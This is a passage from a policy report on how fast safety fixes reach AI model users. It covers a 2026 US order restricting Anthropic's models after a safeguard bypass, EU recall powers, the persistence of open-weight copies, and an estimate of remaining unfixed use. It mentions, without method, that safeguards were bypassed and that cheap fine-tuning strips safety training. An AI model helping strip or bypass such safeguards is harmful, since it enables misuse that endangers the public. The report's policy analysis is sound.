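The company later tested other models and found that less capable ones, including some from competitors, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

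This is fairly good evidence that the bypass itself gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what might have followed. A less capable model remains less capable after someone gets around its safeguards, while Fable 5's safeguards restricted abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. An official told Axios that this was why the government did not regard other models as the same kind of threat. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably find a broad bypass eventually. The public evidence doesn't show how close anyone was to finding one in June.

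Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the June order met none of these conditions.

### Eighteen days to agree on a repair

The directive restricted who could use the models but did not specify what Anthropic had to change about them. Anthropic said the directive also gave no details of the security concern, so the company had no published test to check a repaired model against.

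Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met officials almost every day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. It cites press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. That Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a way to judge which future bypasses were seriously dangerous.

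Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government could limit who used it. Officials approved more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter also covered the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic.

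Fable 5 had to wait for a change to its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

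The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had got worse. Anthropic promised to make the filter more precise. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back slightly later than Anthropic's direct customers.

Anthropic made several promises at the same time:

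- Government testers will get earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- A team will monitor the main channels for reporting bypasses around the clock, and outside researchers can submit what they find in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws.

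Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

Anthropic has not published when the filter was ready, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 18 days went into engineering. Negotiation clearly took up a good deal of that time. The government eventually accepted an imperfect filter, and the two sides might have agreed sooner if they had first settled what counted as good enough.

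Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting one. Anthropic proposes scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says it will start deploying temporary protections against the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms their severity.

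A common scale could shorten the next dispute, but only if governments accept the scores. The companies drafting the scale would lose money if one of their own models scored high, which is a reason to have someone else do the scoring.

### The legal basis of the order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for controlling chip exports to China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

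Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. The export rules cover releasing technology to a foreign person, and someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. But under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States isn't this kind of export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

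Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. One company sued the government on 23 June, a week before the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

The order was fast partly because few people had to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). House members had already asked, in their own letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), whether Commerce had skipped a consultation and public notice that the statute required.

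This kind of order also depends on a company controlling every copy, and it could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded.

### Other powers to order a fix

European Union law includes powers to correct or recall AI, but most of them are new or do not yet apply. The table compares them with the American measures.

| Power | Who can act | What they can require | How fast | Use so far |
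|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | A licence before foreign nationals get access | On receipt | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Changes to a general-purpose model, or its restriction, withdrawal or recall | No fixed limit | No known use; applies from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authorities | Correction, withdrawal or recall of a risky AI system | Within 15 working days at most | No known use; applies from 2 August 2026 |
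| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider of a high-risk system | It must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | Immediately | Not yet in application |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Software makers, supervised by national authorities | Security updates and reports of exploited flaws | First report within 24 hours | Reporting from September 2026, updates from December 2027 |
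| US accord of September 2026 | Nobody can issue an order | Companies volunteer to accept audits and other checks | First deadline 31 December 2026 | Under way |

Article 93 is the closest European equivalent to the June order. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the Act applies to companies outside the EU if they offer such models there (amended text, Osborne Clarke, 2026). The Commission formally requests a measure, but it can fine a company that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

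The Commission would probably move more slowly than Commerce did. Before it can demand safety measures against a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find serious, substantiated grounds for concern. It may also hold talks with the developer before making a request, and it can make commitments from those talks binding. This process gives a developer more chance to dispute the facts than Anthropic had in June, but it leaves a dangerous model in use for longer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets detailed rules for some proceedings under the Act.

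Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties, including Article 20, for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. National authorities can already use Article 79, but they can't use it to enforce most of the high-risk rules until those dates.

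The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also provide free security updates, usually for at least five years, and install them automatically by default where that suits the product. National authorities will be able to order corrections or recalls.

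This would make one of the most effective methods from web security a legal requirement, but how far it would apply to AI is uncertain. The Act may cover an app that depends on its maker's hosted model, but not a model offered only as an online service. It is also unclear whether a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards counts as a security flaw under the Act.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors may help companies find flaws sooner, but these measures set no deadline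 for fixing them.

An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. The framework was still secret on 9 September, when ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the president to publish it. Although the system is voluntary, companies have strong reasons to cooperate. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure.

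## 2022 to 2026: fixing models whose weights are public

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening because it and its partners ran every copy, but a developer can't switch off a model whose weights are public. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the developer also can't guarantee anyone will adopt a fix, and that products built on the weights inherit their flaws. When Casper and colleagues checked, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

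Most of the long delays on the web came from neglect, but some people keep a flawed open-weight model because they want the flaw. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's built-in safeguards, and Casper and colleagues mention thousands of shared text models that people have altered for this purpose. A fix can therefore protect careful owners without stopping people who intend harm.

### From the developer to the private copy

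A repaired model may go through several intermediaries before it reaches its user. The main download site is Hugging Face, where developers publish models and anyone can upload altered versions.

| Where the copy is | Who can act | What they can do | What outsiders can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | The developer | Publish repaired weights and delete the old files | Release dates and downloads |
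| Download site | The site's operator | Remove copies, warn users, offer safer files | Downloads and copies still listed |
| Hosted service | The company serving the model | Replace the model or filter its answers | Versions the company lists |
| Derivative | Whoever made it | Rebuild it from the repaired model | Derivatives whose makers name the original |
| Private copy | Its owner | Install the repaired version or delete the old one | Only servers left open to the internet |

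*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do with a hosted model: monitor its use, limit requests, revoke access, update safeguards and shut it down. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy and may not know that it exists.

Derivative models multiply the work of fixing models whose weights are public. Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 generated text, according to *Spanner* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) put the number of text models at just over 200,000 in July 2025, so it roughly doubled in 16 months. Many of these models descend from a much smaller number of original releases.

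*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models. One of these, a Granite 3.1 model from IBM, had 18 direct derivatives. Five were *fine-tunes*, made by training the model further, and the other 13 were *quantizations*, which store the same weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

If IBM repaired the original, the makers of the quantizations could compress the new weights as before. The makers of the fine-tunes would have to train again and retest. Some derivatives have derivatives of their own, whose makers would have to wait for these repairs. A model merged from several others might need a new merge each time one of them changed.

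Published counts miss many of these copies. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts a derivative only if its maker has labeled it with the original model's name and people have downloaded it more than five times. It also leaves out re-uploads in formats meant for running a model on one's own computer. These rules are reasonable for measuring which developers others build on, but the files they exclude are the most likely to end up as private copies that nobody updates.

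Researchers are trying to trace which models descend from which without relying on labels. *Spanner* proposes a way to estimate how closely two models are related using only their weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that people can evade tracing methods with some effort, and that the main obstacle to using these methods is getting download sites to build them in.

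### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its copies

The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway created in 2022, is one of the best documented. Developers trained the model on LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to images with their captions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Researchers at Stanford and the nonprofit Thorn report that people are using open image generators to make child sexual abuse material |
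| 19 December 2023 | Stanford researchers report links to such material in LAION-5B, and the nonprofit LAION withdraws the dataset |
| 29 August 2024 | Runway removes Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face |
| 30 August 2024 | LAION publishes a cleaned dataset |

The model stayed on Runway's page for 254 days after the finding about its training data. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that it had more than 6 million downloads in the month before its removal, more than any other image generator on the site. Download counts overstate the number of users, because one program can download the same model many times.

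Safety may not have been the reason for the removal. The safety researchers writing in IEEE Spectrum had been asking Hugging Face why it hosted the model, and they thought their questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them it hadn't taken the model down. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

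Copies remained easy to find. Civitai, another site for sharing image models, still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of derivatives. A spokesperson said Civitai would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Other users had put copies on Hugging Face itself. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* for one copy describes it as a mirror of Runway's deleted page. Another page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, directs readers to a file identical to Runway's original, which the page's maintainers keep for purposes such as testing old models.

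The removal also affected people who had done nothing wrong, because programs that requested the model under Runway's name could no longer fetch it. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, a user called muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others to use a different one. The easiest way to get a program working again was to request the model from a mirror, which would supply the same flawed weights. A provider can put a repaired model behind an existing alias, but Runway offered no repaired version of 1.5 under the old name.

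### What removal from a site achieves

Bengio and colleagues think removing a model from download sites significantly hinders many casual users with bad intentions, though determined ones can still find copies. The UK AI Security Institute also expects that halting downloads would slow a model's spread. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a weak test of these views, because people could still find it by searching the same site for its name.

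In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users had often made sexual images without consent with these models. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

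That is about a tenth of the deleted models, although people were still re-uploading them. Civitai had announced the ban in advance. Its users organised an archive before the deletions and shared a program for uploading models in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People had to know about a separate website that listed where each copy was. Needing the website probably stopped some casual users, but not anyone who had joined the archivists' group.

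People could look up a deleted model in the archive's index by its hash, and a download site could use the same hashes to block exact re-uploads automatically. Changing the file would defeat this check, and people often change files for innocent reasons. The Stable Diffusion archive, for example, contains the original file and a second version that stores the weights at lower precision and so has a different hash.

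Withdrawing a model quickly doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In April 2024, a Microsoft team withdrew its language model WizardLM-2 about a day after publishing it, explaining that the team had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the weights and soon put them back online.

### A cleaned dataset and the models trained on the old one

LAION was more successful than Runway at producing a fix because it could publish a corrected version of the same dataset. LAION (2024) describes matching the dataset against about 16 million hashes of known or suspected abuse images from child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found. Many of the other links were probably already dead.

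The repair took 255 days. LAION received its last list of suspected abuse images on 24 April 2024, so about half the time went into gathering the lists and half into the remaining work. LAION complains that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months, and that LAION learned of the report from journalists one day before publication. If so, some of the delay occurred before the flaw became public and is not counted in the 255 days.

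Owners of old copies could clean them without downloading the new dataset, by comparing its index with their own and deleting whatever was missing from the new version. The comparison gives a list of tens of millions of entries, nearly all of them harmless, so nobody can use it to locate the few illegal images. LAION urged everyone to switch to the new version or clean their copies, but it had no way to make them do so or to count how many did.

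Cleaning the dataset could not change models that developers had already trained on the old version, so those models needed a separate fix. According to ABC News, David Thiel, who led the Stanford investigation, praised LAION's work but called for the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images to be withdrawn.

This case also supports one argument for openness. Outsiders could find the problem because LAION had published the dataset, and LAION argues that this kind of scrutiny is how open datasets improve. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that publishing weights allows more people to look for flaws, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them. Outside inspection helps people discover flaws sooner, but has much less effect on how quickly owners install repairs.

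### Moving models to a safer file format

Hugging Face's move to a safer file format for model weights resembles an ordinary software migration. For years, many developers stored weights in *pickle*, a format from the programming language Python. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone opens it, so a model file from a stranger could install malicious software. A newer format, *safetensors*, stores only the numbers and a description of them.

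Hugging Face built a tool that converts a model's files and sends the owner a *pull request*, a proposed change that takes effect when the owner accepts it. The owner doesn't have to convert or retrain anything. Yet *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not accepted 83.5% of these pull requests.

This doesn't mean 83.5% of models were unsafe. Some owners may have uploaded a safetensors file themselves, and others may have abandoned models that hardly anyone downloads. The study's figure counts every request equally, so it doesn't measure how much of the site's traffic had moved to the new format. In the discussions the researchers read, developers knew about the danger of pickle, and one thought the industry was likely to move to safetensors because of it.

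Even so, the result suggests that sending fixes to owners is an unreliable way to repair open models. Most owners had not accepted the fix, though it was ready, free and specific to each model. The emails about Heartbleed drew a better response even though recipients had to do much more work, but those emails concerned an emergency. A popular program for loading models could achieve more by refusing pickle files, as browsers did with SHA-1 certificates.

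### The software that runs the model

A private copy of a model needs a program to run it, and that program can have its own security flaws. Updating the program doesn't update the weights, or vice versa, so an owner can keep one current while the other is years out of date.

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measured this for Ollama, a popular program for running open models. For 362 days from 14 February 2025, the researchers recorded Ollama servers that anyone could reach over the internet. They logged which version a server was running about 4.4 million times.

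Until September 2025, enough server owners installed new Ollama releases that the most common version kept changing to a newer one. After that, older versions became prominent in the monthly rankings. Owners may have stopped updating, or the more careful ones may have closed their servers to outsiders, so that the researchers saw mainly neglected machines. In either case, servers running old versions were still reachable months after newer ones came out.

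The models on these servers varied even more. A very small language model, smollm2:135m, was the most common from July 2025 on, but thousands of others also appeared. To repair all the models in use, a developer would have to reach the owners of each one. A flaw in Ollama itself would be simpler to fix, because one update would cover every server, whatever model it ran.

These figures cover only servers open to strangers, though most security guides recommend keeping them private. Owners who leave a server open are probably slower than average to update, so the study may overstate the delay for everyone else.

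### Patches much smaller than the model

A repaired model's size is one practical reason not to install it. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 13 GB. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a 4.71 MB patch that changes such a model's behaviour without replacing its weights. At 10 megabits per second, the full model takes almost three hours to download and the patch takes about four seconds.

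A language model first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. The patch is 50 extra lists, which the program places in front of the user's text. It works somewhat like a hidden instruction, except that training sets the numbers directly and they don't correspond to any words.

To make a patch, the developer needs a safer model to imitate. The aim is to find the patch P that minimises

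E[KL(π_safe(· | x) ‖ π_old(· | P, x))]

where x is a prompt, each π gives a model's probabilities for what comes next, and KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. E means the average over many prompts. In other words, the old model with the patch should respond as much like the safer model as possible.

Calculating this exactly requires access to both models' probabilities, which a developer may not have. The researchers instead used the models' written answers to train the patch in two stages. They trained it first to reproduce the safer model's answers, then to favour those answers over the old model's answers to the same prompts. For one model, this took 1.7 hours.

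They tested the patches with prompts known to provoke toxic text. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts.

| Model | No patch | Written instruction to be safe | Patch | The safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

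The patch worked far better than a written instruction, and on two of the three models it beat the safer model it imitated. But with the patch, Llama-3-8B could still give a toxic answer to almost half of the prompts, and its text became noticeably less fluent by the researchers' measure. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the results may not carry over to the large open models of 2026.

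Combining patches was harder. Arif and colleagues made one patch against toxic text and another against gender bias, then averaged the two. With the averaged patch, every test prompt led to a toxic answer. Training the toxicity patch further on the bias problem worked better, but the share of toxic answers still rose from 43% to 58%, even though the researchers kept including examples of toxic text. A developer that found a new flaw each month would have to check that every new patch hadn't weakened the earlier ones.

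Customers install the patch themselves and can remove it at any time, so they can easily go back to the original model if the patch causes trouble. This also means the patch spreads only as fast as customers choose to install it. A hospital running a model on its own computers would have good reason to use one, but someone who wanted toxic output would leave it off.

### How old models fall out of use

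Owners may also stop using a flawed model when a better one comes out. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers speed this up by publishing a safer replacement when they withdraw a model. This may be the most realistic way to reduce the number of private copies in use, because it gives owners a reason other than safety to switch.

There is some evidence that users switch to newer models quickly. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The other five were older or less advanced, which neither supports nor rules out quick replacement.

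*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) measures the decline using a model's *lifespan*, the length of time its use stays at or above half of its peak. The study finds that these lifespans have been getting shorter among scientists.

A model can still have many users when its lifespan ends. If its downloads peaked at 6 million a month, it would have 3 million a month at that point. The measure is also relative to each model's own peak, so it does not distinguish a model that disappears soon afterwards from one that keeps some users for a long time. Scientists have reasons to adopt new models, such as wanting their results to look current, that may not apply to a business whose software already works.

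Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how slow replacement can be. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the model's training, released later versions and told IEEE Spectrum that they had better safeguards. But the 2022 model was still Hugging Face's most popular image generator in August 2024. Models derived from it probably helped keep it in use, because people who switched to a newer model had to give up the derivatives they relied on. Its lighter filtering may have attracted other users. Stanford had identified an early, lightly filtered version as the most popular model for making explicit images.

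### Preventing the flaw before release

Developers can't recall weights once they publish them, so the last reliable chance to fix a model is before release. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on their models.

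One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this and found it more than ten times as effective as defences added after training at resisting later attempts to train the model for harmful purposes. It did not significantly reduce the model's general performance.

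Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss didn't work. Filtering seems to help most with removing a whole technical subject and least with changing general habits, such as toxic language. In one project, it took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

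Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that never learned how attacks work would probably be worse at helping people defend their systems. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

Developers can also release a model in stages, for example by hosting it first and publishing its weights later. The UK AI Security Institute notes that this lets them monitor how people use the model at each stage. Until the weights are public, the developer can still change the model for everyone or decide not to release them. A longer hosted period would give users and outside testers more time to find flaws while the developer can still repair them. It would also delay the benefits of open weights, such as letting people keep sensitive data on their own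 computers and letting researchers study the model in detail. Casper and colleagues say that releasing DeepSeek R1's weights made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

Both methods depend on knowing what to look for. A developer can filter out material about biological weapons because it already considers them a danger, but filtering won't remove a problem that nobody has thought of, and a short trial may not reveal one. OpenAI's testers tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its launch and didn't recognise how serious the problem was.

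Some researchers conclude that developers shouldn't publish the weights of the most capable models. Toh and Jain propose that regulators run three levels of access, with open weights for less capable systems and only monitored access to the strongest. They also cite an opposing view from a 2024 US government report, which concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights but recommended monitoring for evidence that would. Bengio and colleagues describe a narrower test based on how much risk a release adds to what existing models already make possible. They warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

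Any such limit would face the problem that certificate authorities had with SHA-1. A developer that holds back its weights may lose users to a rival without reducing the danger, unless the same rule covers both. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

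## How long a safety fix for AI would take: an estimate

A safety fix for a popular AI model would probably reach users of the developer's own chatbot within days and most business customers within months, but it might never reach many private copies. Nobody appears to have published an estimate that covers all three groups. One way to produce one is to apply the formula for the unfixed share to each group separately, using that group's own half-life h and long tail L. The total time also includes finding the flaw and building the fix.

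### Four groups of users

People who use a chatbot or a model alias get fixes fastest. Free ChatGPT users had the old GPT-4o back about a day after OpenAI began restoring it, and Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in under five hours. A half-life of one day is reasonable, or up to a week if the provider releases the fix in stages. L is zero because users can't keep the old version.

Customers on snapshots mostly wait until the provider forces them to move. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved projects off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of these moves came after the model's shutdown date. Only 27% of the late moves came within a month of the shutdown, and 55% within three months.

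Shutting down a snapshot still counts as a fix, so the lag depends mainly on how much notice the provider gives, usually 60 days to six months. Cloud companies with their own schedules have extended this lag by up to 16 months. If customers moved off the snapshot at a steady rate during a 60-day notice period, the half-life would be about 30 days.

Old models that aren't shut down keep many of their users. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) put adoption of GPT-4o at 22% in March 2026, similar to that of the much newer GPT-5.4.

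Companies that serve open-weight models can act quickly. Abraham and Bucknall note that Groq, a hosting company, automatically sends requests for some old Llama models to newer versions. But a popular model may have many hosts, and each has to act. Li, He and colleagues found 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025 (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). Customers also kept requesting older versions after newer ones came out.

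Private copies are the hardest to estimate. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 451 series of software releases from 310 open-source projects that used open models. Developers replaced a model in only 5.1% of these series and removed one in 8.2%. Most of them probably had no safety reason to switch, so the figures reflect ordinary habits more than how developers would respond to a safety warning.

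Warnings don't seem to remove old models from use either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe and found 3,757 (22%) still named in public code on GitHub. One flagged model had 24 derivatives, of which only four had moved to the safer safetensors format. About the same proportion of owners accepted Hugging Face's offer to convert their files. A name in public code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and some flagged models exist only for testing.

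No one has measured a half-life for private copies, so the table's range comes from web servers, where the half-life was about 100 days for Debian's weak keys and three years for SSL 3. The lower figure for L is close to the 9% tail for flaws known to be exploited, and the higher figure comes from the safetensors conversions.

| Group | h | L | Main measured cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted aliases | Hours to 7 days | 0 | GPT-4o's restoration, Fable 5's shutdown |
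| Snapshots, including resellers | 30 to 180 days | 0 | Notice periods, Kim, Amazon's later end dates |
| Open weights served by companies | 7 days to 1 year | 0 to 20% | Groq's redirection, Li and colleagues |
| Private copies | 100 days to 3 years | 10% to 85% | Debian's keys, SSL 3, safetensors, Nguyen and colleagues |

The ranges for aliases and snapshots are based on AI cases. The other two ranges involve much more guesswork, especially the upper limit of 20% for companies that serve open weights.

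### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a flawed model has 100 units of use, such as requests or customers. Sixty are on aliases (h = 1 day, L = 0), 25 on snapshots (h = 60 days, L = 0) and 15 on open weights, whether a company serves them or the owner runs them privately (h = 365 days, L = 30%).

For open weights, the number still unfixed after t days is

15 × [0.3 + 0.7 × 2^(−t/365)]

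By this calculation, 14.4 units are still unfixed after 30 days. The same calculation for snapshots gives 17.7. Almost all the aliases have been fixed by then, so about 32 units remain unfixed in total.

| Days after the fix | Aliases | Snapshots | Open weights | Total unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 23 | 15 | 38 |
| 30 | 0 | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| 90 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
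| 365 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 730 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The fix reaches most users in the first week, then spreads slowly. Open-weight copies make up only 15% of use at the start, but about two-thirds of all use of the flawed system over the first year.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, except in the last two rows, which set every half-life and tail to the fast or slow end of its range. For open weights, the table uses the range for private copies.

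| Change | Unfixed after 30 days | Unfixed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 10 |
| Aliases: h = 7 days | 35 | 10 |
| Snapshots: h = 30 days | 27 | 10 |
| Snapshots: h = 180 days | 37 | 16 |
| Open weights: h = 100 days | 31 | 6 |
| Open weights: h = 3 years | 32 | 13 |
| Open weights: L = 10% | 32 | 9 |
| Open weights: L = 85% | 33 | 14 |
| Open weights: 45 units of use instead of 15 | 55 | 29 |
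| Everything fast | 25 | 3 |
| Everything slow | 40 | 21 |

The share of use on open-weight models matters most, but it is hard to measure. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Open-weight models earned about 15% of the money spent there, but their share would be about three times as large by another measure of usage. Neither figure covers people who use ChatGPT directly or run a model on their own computer.

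If the shares are right, the first-month figure stays between 25 and 40 even when every half-life and tail changes at once. The one-year figure varies about eightfold, so any estimate of how many copies would still be unsafe after a year is much less certain.

A smooth curve also describes snapshots poorly. Kim found that 89% of projects that moved off Anthropic's retired models did so after the shutdown. If customers behaved this way during a 60-day notice period, about 38 units would remain unfixed after a month, compared with 32 on the smooth curve. The total would then fall to 14 on day 60, when the curve gives 26.

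The formula also assumes that the fix works. If it prevented only 80% of harmful answers, the 90 repaired units in the example would still give as many harmful answers as 18 unrepaired ones. The total after a year would match that of about 28 unrepaired units, nearly as bad as tripling the use of open weights. Even a partial fix can be worth releasing quickly, but developers should measure how well it works as well as how far it has spread.

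### Why the unfixed share is not the risk

How much harm remains after a partial fix depends on whom the flaw hurts. If a chatbot encourages its users to harm themselves, each repaired copy protects the people who use it, so the harm falls roughly in line with the share of copies still unfixed. But someone who wants weapons instructions will look for a copy that still provides them, so cutting the unfixed share from 10% to 1% would hardly affect a person who knew where to look.

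Heartbleed was different because an attacker could steal secrets only from a server that had the flaw. Patching a server protected it, even if others remained unpatched. Someone misusing an AI model, however, can choose which copy to use.

They can also undo the repair. Toh and Jain cite research showing that a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove a model's safety training. Nobody has to test the altered version before people use it, even if the developer tested the original carefully. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so an unrepaired private copy could help someone attack a hosted model.

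The unfixed share may understate how much the first few days matter. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a software flaw into a working attack, leaving less time to patch. A way around a model's safeguards can spread even faster, since it may be text that anyone can copy.

Fixing hosted models is still worthwhile when open ones remain unsafe. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Someone who could no longer exploit a flaw in a leading hosted model might therefore have to use a less capable model, at least until open models caught up.

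### How far cryptography is a guide

Owners of both web servers and AI software worry that a change will break something that works. Kim found that some replacement models rejected settings the old ones had accepted, so changing the model's name in the code wasn't enough. Yet only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned testing the new model's answers. Many owners apparently delay switching models and then switch without checking for the problems they feared.

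Deadlines that can be moved seem to have little effect in either field, as with Microsoft's deadline for SHA-1. Google postponed the shutdown of its Gemini 2.0 Flash model from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and Kim found no surge in projects leaving the model around either date. By contrast, in the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, fixes arrived at 25 times their earlier rate. The difference could also be because fewer of the projects studied depended on Google's model.

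A few companies have a large influence in both cases. Wickramasinghe and colleagues traced most post-quantum adoption to Cloudflare and Fastly, and Li and colleagues found that five model families accounted for 87% of the open-weight model demand shown in their paper. So developers may have only a few models to repair, but dozens of hosts may still have to install the fixes.

The comparison with SHA-1 certificates is weakest for private copies of a model, which can keep running without anyone else's cooperation. Unless something blocks them, as browsers blocked SHA-1 certificates, the last unfixed copies could stay in use much longer than the last of those certificates did.

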